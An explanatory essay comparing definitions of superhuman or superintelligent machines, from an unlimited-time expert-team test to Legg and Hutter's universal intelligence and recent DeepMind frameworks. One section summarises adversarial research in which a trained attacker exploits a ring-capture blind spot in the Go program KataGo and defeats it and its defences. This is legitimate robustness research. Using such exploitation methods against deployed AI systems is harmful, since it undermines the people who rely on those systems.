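# Defining a machine as smarter than humans by the problems expert teams cannot solve

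## The definition and its four conditions

Under the proposed expert-team definition, a machine is smarter than humans if it solves a problem that no team of human experts could solve, even with unlimited time. It is one of many attempts to define terms like "superhuman" and "superintelligence". "Superintelligence" usually means a mind or system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Computers multiply faster than people, remember more and play better chess, yet hardly anyone would call a pocket calculator smarter than a person. The expert-team definition is meant to specify what more a machine would have to do.

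The definition circulates in discussions of AI without an agreed author, but parts of it have appeared in print. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", a passage that opens *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* in the online essay Situational Awareness. Good compares the machine with a single man. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building such systems, also compares it with groups, describing a superintelligence as able to perform intellectual feats that "no human or even collection of humans can". This is close to the expert-team definition but differs greatly in letting a machine qualify through speed alone. The expert-team definition rules this out by giving the humans unlimited time.

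Taken apart, the definition has four conditions:

1. The machine solves some problem.
2. The comparator is a team of experts.
3. The team has unlimited time.
4. The team still could not solve the problem.

The first condition is that the machine must solve a particular problem. Fluent conversation is not enough, and neither is a vast number of artificial neurons.

The definition compares the machine with a team because a single person is too easy to beat. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* points out that a hospital can treat many more kinds of illness than anyone who works there. Measured against one doctor, a hospital is already superhuman, and so is any machine that merely combines the skills of several ordinary specialists. A team already has those combined skills, and it also has more people to do the work. A machine that reads a million X-rays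 while one radiologist reads fifty is doing something that more radiologists could also do.

The team is made up of experts so that a machine can't qualify through knowledge alone. A machine that could recite the side effects of every licensed drug would beat nearly any layperson, but this would only show that it had the contents of the reference books, which a pharmacologist has also read. Another reason to prefer experts, given in the forum post *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, is that laypeople have so little experience of most tasks that "beating most humans" at coding or chess has no very definite meaning.

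The same post contains the closest published counterpart to the time condition. It describes a framework for grading artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do all kinds of human intellectual work. The explainer *What is the t-AGI framework?* links the framework to Richard Ngo. A system is a "t-AGI" if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time t for the task. A one-second AGI would have to beat them at answering trivia questions and recognising objects in pictures, and longer times add harder tasks. An extension of the framework adds a number of people: a (t,n)-AGI beats any group of n humans who work together for time t. If t grows without limit, this closely resembles the expert-team definition, except that the t-AGI framework requires success on most tasks and the expert-team definition requires it on only one.

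The fourth condition concerns what the team could do, not what any team has done. Many questions in mathematics and the sciences remain open because few people have cared to work on them. A machine that settles one of these does not meet the condition just because no team had settled it before.

These conditions overlap. With unlimited time, one person can do the work of a hundred, and a layman can go to university. So the team and its expertise add something only if humans have limits that time does not remove, such as limited memory or talents that cannot be acquired by study. Whether such limits exist is one of the main disagreements between supporters and critics of the definition.

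### The definition as a formula

It helps to write the definition out. Let A be a machine and b its budget, that is, the time, money or computing steps that a solver may spend. Let P stand for a problem, H for a team of human experts and t for a length of time. The sign ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Then A is smarter than humans if and only if

**∃P: (A solves P within b) and (∀H ∀t: H does not solve P by time t).**

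The formula means that there is a problem that the machine solves within its budget and that no expert team solves, however long it works. The formula has to cover every team that could exist and every effort it could make, because otherwise it would lose the "could" of the fourth condition.

In the definition, "there is a problem" comes before "for every team", so the machine must solve a single problem that no team can solve. Reversing the order gives the weaker claim that for every team, there is some problem the machine solves and that team does not, though the problem may differ from team to team. A machine competent in both chemistry and music might meet this weaker condition against any team of chemists and any team of musicians, without ever being compared with a team that combines the two. The two claims are equivalent if teams can merge and a merged team keeps every ability its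 parts had. The weaker claim then implies that the machine solves some problem that the team of all experts cannot, and no smaller team can solve that problem either.

"Every team" also includes the well-run ones. *Superintelligence 5*, a discussion of the forms a superintelligence might take, describes companies, governments and academic fields as slow-moving compared with the people in them. A slow committee's failure to solve a problem is no evidence about what a better team would do.

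The condition "every length of time" makes the definition easy to refute in a given case but very hard to confirm. If even one team succeeds at any date, however remote, the second half of the formula is false. Failures up to a given date can't establish it, because a team could still succeed later.

A solution has to include grounds for the answer, such as a proof or a successful prediction. Suppose P is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is true. If one team answers yes and another answers no, one of them is right. If a correct answer were enough, some team would therefore solve any yes-or-no question, and the machine could never win on one.

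### A calculator, a chess engine and a new physics

A pocket calculator multiplies two eight-digit numbers in an instant. It solves a problem, so it meets the first condition. But any competent team can do the same multiplication on paper in a few minutes, so the calculator fails the fourth, as most people would want.

The definition gives the wrong result if the problem P includes a deadline. If P is "multiply these numbers within a tenth of a second", no human team can solve it, however long it has to prepare, so a calculator seems to be smarter than humans. The third condition was meant to exclude speed, but a deadline in P makes speed count again. The definition therefore needs a rule that P may not contain a deadline, which the usual one-sentence version lacks.

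The chess engine raises the same difficulty in a less artificial form. In 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM computer, beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. American Scientist's *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* attributes the win mainly to speed, because the computer could search billions of moves while a person searches perhaps hundreds. If the ratio is ten million to one, one person would need more than a thousand years to match an hour of the machine's searching, and a hundred people who shared the work perfectly would need a little over eleven. Both times are finite, so people with unlimited time could finish the search.

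Arbital's *Mechanical Turk (example)* notes that a programmer may know how to solve chess with infinite computing power, by following every possible line of play to its end, and still be 47 years away from a program that works with the computing power available. That was the time between Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on programming a computer for chess and Deep Blue's victory. Much of the achievement in those years lay in making the search feasible with limited computing power, which gives no advantage against opponents without that limit.

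If the problem is to find the best move in a given position, the engine fails the definition. But Deep Blue became famous for winning a timed match, so the engine may pass if the time limit is part of the problem. Without a limit, the humans could think about each move for as long as they liked, and nobody knows how such a match would end. Winning a match may also not count as solving a problem, since success depends on the opponent. The blog essay *are mathematicians in jeopardy* (2011) notes that Deep Blue made mistakes, lost games and never solved chess.

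A machine might produce a wholly new physical theory that predicts, say, the masses of particles that physicists today can only measure. If experiments confirmed the predictions, the machine would deserve to pass as much as anything could. It would have solved a problem that experts had worked on for decades, with no deadline.

Under the definition, the machine's success counts only if physicists would not have found the theory in another thousand years, and the success itself doesn't show that. The theory might need one odd idea that some graduate student would have had in 2090, or a chain of ideas that no group of people could ever hold together. From the outside, the two cases may look exactly alike on the day of the announcement. Once the machine has published its theory, physicists can also learn it and derive the masses themselves, so the comparison is meaningful only if the team works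 without seeing the machine's answer. The one-sentence version of the definition leaves out this rule too.

The definition is clearest about the calculator, a case where nobody needed it, and least clear about the machine it seems designed to identify.

### What the formula leaves open

The expert-team formula requires only one problem, so a machine that solved one beyond all human teams, and could do nothing else, would be smarter than humans. A blog post from the Poggio Lab at MIT defines A as "strictly more intelligent" than B if A is at least as intelligent as B and B is not at least as intelligent as A. The expert-team formula has something like the second condition, since the machine can do something humans cannot, but nothing like the first. Under this formula, the machine and humans can therefore each be smarter than the other, which is odd because comparisons like "smarter" and "taller"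 usually hold in only one direction.

Rival definitions avoid this by requiring breadth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, grades performance within one class of problems from subhuman to optimal, and reserves "superintelligence" for a system that is strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, in all cognitive domains. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) requires a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and at useful tasks outside the human domain.

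A second gap is that the definition doesn't say which tools the team may use, and this can decide whether a machine passes. If the team has no tools, not even paper, a machine that multiplies two 100-digit numbers might pass, because few people could keep the working in their heads. But if every tool is allowed, the team can use machine A itself, so no machine can ever pass. A natural compromise between these unwanted results is to allow whatever tools existed before A did. The test then gets harder with each generation of machines, and "smarter than humans" comes to mean something like "smarter than humans with last year's software". Even allowing pencil and paper raises a related problem, since a patient team might use them to carry out the machine's own program by hand.

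The formula also doesn't specify whether A is one agent or a thousand working together. An agent here is a running copy of an AI model that takes actions, uses tools and can exchange messages with other copies. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* uses the word "agency" instead of "agent" to include well-coordinated groups. The distinction matters in practice because companies can copy a model far more easily than they can train a new expert. *Situational Awareness*, whose author runs an investment firm, forecasts perhaps 100 million human-equivalents working on AI research at once. If A may be a group of that size, it seems fair that H may be one too.

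Human experts can sometimes confirm a solution they could never have found, because checking a solution can be far easier than finding one. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number may be hopeless, but anyone can multiply two proposed factors and look at the result. Solutions to other problems are harder to check. *are mathematicians in jeopardy* contains an invented news report, dated February 2026, in which an IBM machine produces a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in a paper of more than 100 pages, which experts have only begun to read. Until they finish, nobody knows whether the first condition holds. If a solution were so long or so strange that no team could check it, the formula might be true of the machine without anyone being able to confirm it.

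More formal definitions can still depend on human judges. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) defines a superhuman machine in the language of game theory, but one of its conditions relies on human experts to judge whether the machine's strategy is below average. These experts need not be the best players, just as a boxing judge, in the paper's example, need not box at the top level. Microsoft and OpenAI also turned to expert judgment in October 2025, when they revised their agreement so that an independent expert panel would verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* raises the question of how the panel is supposed to decide.

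The last gap is that the definition ignores method. A machine may reach a solution by search, generating and testing many candidates, or it may understand why the solution works and be able to explain it or apply it to new problems. Under the definition, a proof that consists only of millions of checked cases counts as much as one that rests on a new idea. *Brute intelligence* considers a computer that solves a thirty-year-old mathematics problem in a weekend by churning through conjectures. The essay calls the computer "not necessarily smarter than today's mathematicians, but it's faster", then asks what that difference amounts to if the computer is fast enough. The expert-team definition separates speed from intelligence by whether the mathematicians would eventually solve the problem, but it does not address the computer's reliance on search.

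The definition must also exclude some methods of solving a problem. Suppose a program types symbols at random and happens to produce a correct proof of a very hard theorem. If that counts as solving the problem, then a team of experts could solve it too, by tossing coins and recording the results. Luck can't count for either the machine or the experts, or no machine could pass on any problem with a written solution. So A must be able to solve P in some stronger sense than having once produced the answer, and the formula does not define that sense.

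## Other definitions of smarter-than-human machines

The expert-team definition requires only one success. Most other published definitions require a machine to do well at nearly everything, and they also use different comparisons. Some compare the machine with an ordinary adult, some with the best living specialist, and one recent definition with tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years. Another does not compare the machine with humans at all. Whether a machine counts as smarter than humans depends heavily on what it is compared with and how many tasks it must do well.

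### From one clever man to a whole research field

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses any man at every intellectual activity. He used this definition to argue that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. He called this an "intelligence explosion". The argument requires only that the machine surpass people at designing machines, so if it works, it also works for a machine that is better than every engineer at design but bad at history.

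Good's definition compares the machine with one person at a time, but that person changes with the activity. To surpass everybody at everything, the machine must beat the best chemist at chemistry and the best composer at composing. Because the definition covers every activity, it in effect compares the machine with a kind of team whose members never talk to each other.

In a 1993 essay on the technological singularity, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge distinguished weak from strong superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind is equivalent to a human mind but runs faster. Strong superhumanity involves more than speed, though Vinge found it hard to say precisely what. As an example, he doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would produce any human insight, even after a thousand years of a dog's life. Vinge's essay gives no test for strong superhumanity. The expert-team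 definition in effect offers one, because it allows unlimited time and so excludes weak superhumanity.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the best-known modern definition, which *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes in a table of competing proposals. A superintelligence, in his words, "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". "Humans" here could mean typical humans or the best ones, though his 1998 version specified the best human brains. Unlike the expert-team definition, Bostrom's allows a machine to qualify through speed alone.

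The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) brought a similar wording to a much larger public. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, released it on October 22, 2025, according to a signatory writing in Asia Times. The accompanying explanation describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" could mean each human separately or all humans together. On the first reading, the systems are compared with the best individual at each task. On the second, they are compared with the largest team that could exist, and the definition is close to the expert-team one except in time and breadth. A regulator enforcing the prohibition would have to choose between these readings,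 although people can sign the statement without doing so.

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, replaces the single threshold with a grid. The rows are levels of performance, from "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person) through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults to "superhuman" (better than all humans). The percentiles include only people who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. The two columns are "narrow", for a clearly defined set of tasks, and "general", for a wide range of non-physical tasks.

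In the grid by Morris and colleagues, the superhuman row of the narrow column contains Stockfish, a chess engine, and AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Deep Blue is one row lower. In the general column, they rated the chatbots of 2023 "emerging" and left the higher rows empty. They define artificial superintelligence as the top row of that column, where a system outperforms all humans across a wide range of tasks. The tasks include some that no human can do, and they suggest communicating with animals as an example. This part of the grid is closest to the expert-team definition, because any success at a task no human can do is superhuman.

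The grid still compares machines with individuals. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), also mostly from Google DeepMind, think this standard is too low for superintelligence and compare the machine with large groups. On virtually all tasks, it must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. It should also need no more than about a tenth of the time. With 30,000 experts, the group's work comes to 300,000 person-years per problem. The group is hypothetical, and the machine is measured against the best performance such a group could achieve.

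The experts in this comparison have only the technology, textbooks and other cultural products of 2010. Genewein and colleagues add this limit because better tools make humans more capable, and in the extreme case a team could build a superintelligence and ask it for the answer. The expert-team definition has the same problem. A fixed date solves it but creates another, because a machine built in 2026 has learned from what people published after 2010, including the CRISPR method of editing genes, which dates from 2012. If the machine beats biologists who have never heard of CRISPR, its advantage comes partly from the work of other biologists.

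Genewein and colleagues' definition uses ten years where the expert-team formula has "for every length of time", and "for virtually every problem" where the formula has "there is a problem". The ten-year limit makes the definition easier to satisfy, since a machine may win because ten years was too short for the humans. Requiring the machine to win on virtually every problem, instead of at least one, makes the definition far harder to satisfy.

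Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition that needs no cut-off date. Under it, a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of humans. They decided against it because the bar might be much higher, and because the label "human obsolescence" could mislead readers into thinking that people would have no role left. People would still have to direct the machine towards results that people find worthwhile.

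Legislators have proposed a much lower threshold. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A machine that only equals a person therefore counts as superintelligent, and if "human" means the average adult, some systems on sale today arguably qualify. The bill also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, a criterion that involves no comparison of intelligence.

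A low bar makes sense in a ban, which has to take effect before the dangerous machine exists. The expert-team definition would be nearly useless there, since no court could establish what experts would fail to do in unlimited time. Another American bill, S. 2938, uses a threshold that companies can check in their own records. According to CongressDocket's summary, it defines an "advanced" AI system as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The bill separately defines artificial superintelligence, and that definition includes long-term autonomous operation as well as superhuman cognitive performance.

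### Results good enough for a patent

An older standard, "human-competitive," is narrow like the expert-team definition. John Koza, a pioneer of genetic programming, in which programs evolve through random variation and selection, applied the term to individual results. In software researcher Martin Monperrus's summary, a result is human-competitive if it is at least as good as what a human expert could produce.

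Koza's own criteria were more concrete. He and his colleagues listed eight, and a result needs to meet only one. It qualifies, for example, if it duplicates or improves on a patented invention, if a journal would publish it as new science regardless of whether a machine produced it, or if it at least equals the latest human solution to a long-standing problem that people have solved progressively better. It also qualifies if it holds its own in a regulated contest with human entrants. The criteria mostly compare results with the written record of human work, so a jury can apply them without recruiting people to compete against the machine. The Humies, a yearly prize at a conference on evolutionary computation, have rewarded such results since 2004.

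A single result is enough to meet Koza's definition, as it is for the expert-team definition, but the two treat problems that people have already solved in opposite ways. An earlier human solution helps a program qualify under Koza's definition, and his programs did so partly by reinventing electronic circuits that engineers had patented decades before. Under the expert-team definition, an existing patent would disqualify the problem.

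Monperrus considers the concept of "human-competitive" machines mostly obsolete. One of his milestones is Repairnator, a bot that wrote fixes for open-source software, which human reviewers accepted without noticing that a program had written them. He argues that being human-competitive is now a minimum standard for most digital tasks, and that it is more useful to ask which tasks remain "AI-competitive", meaning that a person does them at least as well as the best available AI. He supports his claim about most digital tasks with a list of fields rather than a measurement, but the list is long enough to show why later definitions require more than matching an expert.

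### Machines that nobody can correct

Yudkowsky has proposed judging a machine by whether a person can improve on its estimates and choices. The machine is epistemically efficient relative to that person if the person can't predict in which direction its estimates are wrong. It is instrumentally efficient if the person can't find a better way of reaching the machine's goals than the one it chooses. A machine can be efficient in both senses and still make mistakes.

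A reader commenting below the AI Impacts article on human groups uses share prices to explain instrumental efficiency. If someone claims to have a secret method for predicting 10% price changes in large American companies from public information, most people who know markets will dismiss the claim without examining it, because they assume the market has already used that information. Chess programs have earned similar trust. When a modern program makes a move that looks like a blunder, a grandmaster with hours to think should conclude that the move is better than it looks. An agent that was instrumentally efficient in general would deserve this trust from all humans on all practical questions. The commenter says no such agent exists yet. Companies, for example, fall short because outsiders regularly notice their mistakes. A reply adds that efficiency is always relative to someone, so a system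 can be efficient relative to a schoolchild but not to a grandmaster.

Efficiency differs from the expert-team definition in breadth and also in allowing ties, since it requires only that no human do better than the machine. A program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly is efficient relative to every human, and any careful adult is also efficient relative to the program. A machine could be efficient in every field and still fail the expert-team definition, if people with enough time would eventually reach each of its answers. Conversely, a machine that solved one problem beyond all human teams might make errors elsewhere that a child could correct.

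### Universal intelligence, a measure without humans

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted to measure humans, dogs, robots and chess programs on the same scale. An IQ score wouldn't do, because it only gives a person's position within a group of people. They collected informal definitions of intelligence from experts and condensed them into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula:

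**Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every μ in E**

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the system to be scored. Formally it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or the probabilities of the possible actions.
- μ is an environment, such as a game, a puzzle or a simulated world. It answers each action with an observation and a reward.
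- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.
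- Σ is the instruction to add everything up, and Υ(π), the total, is the universal intelligence of π.

One of Legg and Hutter's examples is an environment with two actions, "up" and "down", that gives a reward whenever the action differs from the previous one. A system that alternates between the two earns the full reward, one that acts at random earns half on average, and one that always chooses "up" earns nothing. To calculate Υ, one would find a system's expected reward in every environment in E, multiply each by the environment's weight and add up the results.

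The weights are needed because E is infinite, and the total can't stay finite if every environment has the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is preferable. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 and predicts 10 is using it, since a more complicated rule also fits those four numbers but predicts 58.

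The weights give specialists very low scores. Suppose the shortest program for the game of chess is 1,000 bits long. Even a perfect player then gains at most 2^(−1000) from chess, a decimal with about 300 zeros before its first nonzero digit. Deep Blue can only play chess, so its total score is tiny. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very crude learning program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, because that program scores a little in almost every environment. They point out that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its programmers rewrote it.

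No computer can calculate Υ exactly, because no computer can calculate K. If a program could find the Kolmogorov complexity of any string, one could build it into a second program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first whose complexity is above a million bits. The second program might be only a few thousand bits long, yet it would have printed a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so the first program can't exist. (If the first program is very long, the same argument works with a larger number than a million.) One can often find a short program for a given string, but not prove that there is no shorter one, because some of the shorter candidates may run forever and no general method identifies which.

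The choice of programming language is a separate difficulty, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Legg and Hutter reply that translating between languages adds only a fixed number of bits, which is small for any reasonable choice of language. But the bits are in an exponent, so a difference of 100 bits changes a weight by a factor of 2^100. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter concluded that the ranking is entirely subjective, because a contrived enough language can favour almost any behaviour.

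Even so, the formula avoids two faults of the expert-team definition. It gives each system a single number, so a machine and humanity can't each be smarter than the other. And because V is an expected reward, a lucky success adds to the score only in proportion to its probability. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner offers twenty ten-dollar notes one by one to anyone who answers "yes", but shoots whoever answers "yes" to the thirteenth. A dim player who never noticed the pattern might survive by answering "no", but they don't count that as intelligence.

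The formula doesn't provide a human score to beat, and nobody knows where humans fall on its scale. Its upper limit is the score of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI. Legg and Hutter suspect that people, whose brains specialise in processing sensory input, may not do much better than some learning programs. Genewein and colleagues use the measure only loosely, to support the idea of a continuum from human level upwards, and define their thresholds by comparison with people.

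### One problem or nearly all of them

Side by side, the definitions look like this:

| Definition | Measured against | At how many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-team definition | any team of experts, with unlimited time | one |
| Good, ultraintelligent machine | any one man | all intellectual activities |
| Vinge, strong superhumanity | a human mind at any speed | unspecified |
| Bostrom, superintelligence | humans | virtually all domains |
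| Koza, human-competitive | existing human results or contestants | one |
| Yudkowsky, efficiency | whoever tries to improve on the machine | all within a chosen domain |
| Legg and Hutter | nobody | all computable environments, by weight |
| Morris and colleagues, superintelligence | every individual human | most of a wide range |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | "all humans" | essentially all cognitive tasks |
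| Genewein and colleagues | tens of thousands of experts, for ten years | virtually all |
| Sanders and Casar | humans, and a tie is enough | a broad range |

Koza's definition is the only other one in the table that a machine can meet with one result, and he applied his label to the result, not the machine. This caution is reasonable. When a person proves a great theorem, others conclude that she is clever in general, and they are usually right, because human abilities tend to go together. Legg and Hutter note that the standard intelligence tests for people all measure approximately the same thing. A machine's abilities need not go together, as Deep Blue showed, so a single success that would be good evidence of general intelligence in a person may not be evidence that a machine can do anything else.

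Supporters of the expert-team definition could answer that a machine able to solve even one problem beyond every possible human team might need many other abilities too. This may be true if the problem is to develop a new physics. It is less obviously true of a problem that one kind of gigantic calculation could solve, and the definition doesn't distinguish between the two.

Requiring breadth also creates a problem, because "nearly all tasks" means nothing without a list of tasks. Chess can count as one task, or as three if openings, middle games and endings count separately. Someone who divides mathematics finely and social life coarsely can make a theorem-proving machine look nearly universal. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes this the main charge against definitions that rely on superior performance. A result is only as general as the set of tasks behind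 it, and whoever makes the claim chooses that set and can enlarge or shrink it afterwards. The paper also gives the best defence of these definitions, which is practical. If a system does expert-grade work across a wide range of paid jobs, insisting that something further is missing looks like metaphysics.

Morris and colleagues deliberately did not decide which tasks belong on the list or what proportion of them a system must master. They expected the proportion to be very high but below 100%, since individual people are generally intelligent and still fail at many things. They also wanted testers to keep adding new tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that the grid's two columns treat generality as a yes-or-no property. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead propose five levels of generality,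 based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later framework from Google DeepMind, divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, problem solving and social cognition. A system and a large sample of people would take the same private tests of each faculty under the same conditions. Instead of a single verdict, the result would be a profile showing the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty. For example, a system might outperform 99% of the sample in reasoning but less than half of it in learning.

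Burnell and colleagues compare machines with a sample representing adults who have at least finished secondary school, a far weaker standard than an expert team. They accept that no practical sample captures the full range of human ability, so even a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties would need further scrutiny. They considered requiring a system to equal the best person in the sample, but a maximum is hard to estimate reliably because one more volunteer can change it. The expert-team definition depends entirely on such a maximum, taken over every team that could ever exist.

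Requiring breadth can also produce strange exclusions. A machine might cure most cancers and settle the great open problems of mathematics, but be unable to tell a good joke or judge when a friend wants to be left alone. Under a strict reading of "all cognitive tasks", it would not be smarter than humans. "Virtually all" and "essentially all" are meant to prevent such results, but whoever applies the definition must then decide how many failures to allow.

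### Superhuman Go programs that lose to amateurs

These definitions can run into trouble within a single task. The board game Go is a good test because nearly everyone agreed that programs had surpassed humans at it. One such program, KataGo, plays far above the level of the best professionals. In work published in 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. The second program played a very large number of games against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use the copy's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. After this training, it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

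The attacker is not a good Go player and loses to human amateurs. It lets KataGo surround a small group of its stones, so that KataGo's own stones form a closed ring, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo continues to treat the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and loses the whole ring at once. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the project, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during play. The trick also worked against other leading Go programs.

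KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training, but the weakness persisted. In 2024 Tom Tseng, Pelrine, Gleave and others tested three defences: training on positions constructed by hand, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a neural network with a different architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers defeated all three, mostly with new variations on the ring.

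Whether KataGo is superhuman depends on the test. It would beat any professional who played a normal game against it. But if humans may use what they know about it, it does not outperform 100% of them, as the top row of Morris and colleagues' grid requires. It also isn't efficient in Yudkowsky's sense, because an amateur who knows the trick can see that the ring is in danger when the program doesn't detect it. The results also give no consistent ranking of the players, since the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker.

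People found KataGo's weakness with a computer's help, by playing millions of games against a frozen copy of the program. This was arguably unfair to the machine, because nobody can test a human champion that way, and doing so might well reveal a blind spot in him too. But a human who loses to a trick usually sees what happened and avoids it the next time, while KataGo needed retraining and remained vulnerable afterwards.

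None of these defeats matters under the expert-team definition, which requires only one success. A definition that requires reliability would have to specify which opponents the machine must reliably beat and whether they may prepare.

### Several questions in one word

"Superhuman" combines several measurements. One is strength, which has several thresholds: better than the average person, than the average expert, than all but the very best, or than everyone. Chess programs pass all of these, so the word is unambiguous for them. It is less clear for CheXNet, a program that looks for signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. In a 2017 study, it did better than three of the four radiologists it was compared with. Since fewer than 1% of people are radiologists, it was better at the task than at least 99% of humans, but one of the four radiologists could still beat it. If that radiologist retired,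 fewer people would be ahead of the program even though it had not improved.

Machines and people can also be compared by the effort they need to solve a problem. In late 2024, OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.5% on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, where people recruited online averaged about 64%. But o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle and spent roughly $3,000 on it, while a person could do one for about $5, so o3 performed several hundred times worse per dollar. People can also compare well in office work. Monperrus describes someone who skims a 40-page report and extracts the main point in ten minutes, which may be better value than an AI agent that processes every line.

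Many single tasks can also be measured in several ways. Persuasion, for instance, can be measured by audience, by subject and by how long the change of mind lasts, and a machine may be better than humans on one of these measures and worse on another. On this view, it is better to replace the general question with narrower ones, such as when a book written by AI will first become a bestseller, because people can at least agree afterwards on whether that has happened.

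The coarse word is useful in hypotheticals. For example, people can discuss what would happen to wages if a machine were better than every human at every kind of work and cost almost nothing to run. They don't need to measure anything, because the hypothetical already specifies how the machine compares with humans. It also lets people with different expectations about real machines discuss the same thing. But such a machine may never exist. Real systems are better at some tasks than others, and one that is exactly "human-level" across a whole field may be as unlikely as a person who is average in every respect.

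The expert-team definition works well enough as a supposition of this kind. As a test for real machines, it is very strict about ability but puts almost no restriction on effort. Its formula gives the machine a budget b but sets no limit on b, so a machine that used a year of the world's electricity to solve its one problem would pass, as would one that solved it on a laptop.

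## What unlimited time does to the comparison

The expert-team definition gives the team unlimited time, so a machine doesn't count as smarter than humans just because it is faster. But this may rule out every other machine too. A computer reaches its answers through a long series of simple steps, and people can carry out the same steps on paper. With unlimited time, they will eventually reach the same answers.

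### Running the machine's program by hand

Many thousands of people once worked as "computers", doing calculations by rote for businesses, governments and research establishments, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997). In *On Computable Numbers* (1936), Turing started from such a worker to try to establish what can be calculated at all. He divided the worker's activity into operations too simple to divide further, such as changing one symbol, looking at a nearby square of the paper or entering a new state of mind. The next operation depends only on the symbols in view and the current state of mind. Turing then described a machine that performs the same operations in the same order.

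A person can also carry out a machine's program without knowing what it is for, because the program is a finite list of exact instructions. *Are people smarter than machines?* (Maguire, Moser and Maguire, 2020) quotes Turing's 1948 remark that a man with "paper, pencil and rubber, and subject to strict discipline" is in effect a universal machine, which can run any program.

A single person carrying out most modern programs by hand would die long before finishing, but Turing described a procedure that removes this limit too. His worker does one step at a sitting, then leaves a note with instructions for doing the next step and writing the next note. The note replaces the worker's state of mind, so someone else can continue from it, and a team can hand the work down from one generation to the next.

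The objection to the expert-team definition then has four steps:

1. Machine A solves problem P by running a program for a finite number of steps.
2. A person with paper, a pencil and a copy of the program can carry out any one of these steps.
3. A team with unlimited time can carry out all of them.
4. So some team solves P by some time t.

The formula requires that no team ever solves P, so A doesn't satisfy it. The only assumption about A is that it is a computer, so the argument applies to every computer. Problems that no program can solve don't help A satisfy the formula, because A can't solve them either. For example, Turing proved in the same paper that no general method can decide whether any given formula of a standard logical system is provable.

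The argument applies only to calculation. If A also ran a telescope or mixed chemicals, the team would need the same observations. If A makes random choices, as chatbots usually do when they pick their next word, the team can roll dice or use a record of A's choices. The objection would not apply to a machine that relied on a physical process no program could imitate, but nobody is known to have built one.

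A chatbot produces its text in fragments, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Suppose that each fragment takes 2×10^11 arithmetic operations, roughly what a model with 100 billion adjustable numbers needs. A person who did one operation a second by hand, without sleeping, would need about 6,300 years per fragment, or 6.3 million years for an answer of 1,000 fragments. Just writing out the model's 100 billion numbers, at 1,000 to a page, would fill 100 million pages.

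A large team would be much faster. If all eight billion people alive shared the work perfectly, they would finish a fragment every 25 seconds. In practice, many operations depend on the results of earlier ones, and people make mistakes. With one slip in every 10,000 operations, a single fragment would contain 20 million errors. The team could repeat each operation until the results agreed, which would take longer, but the definition allows unlimited time.

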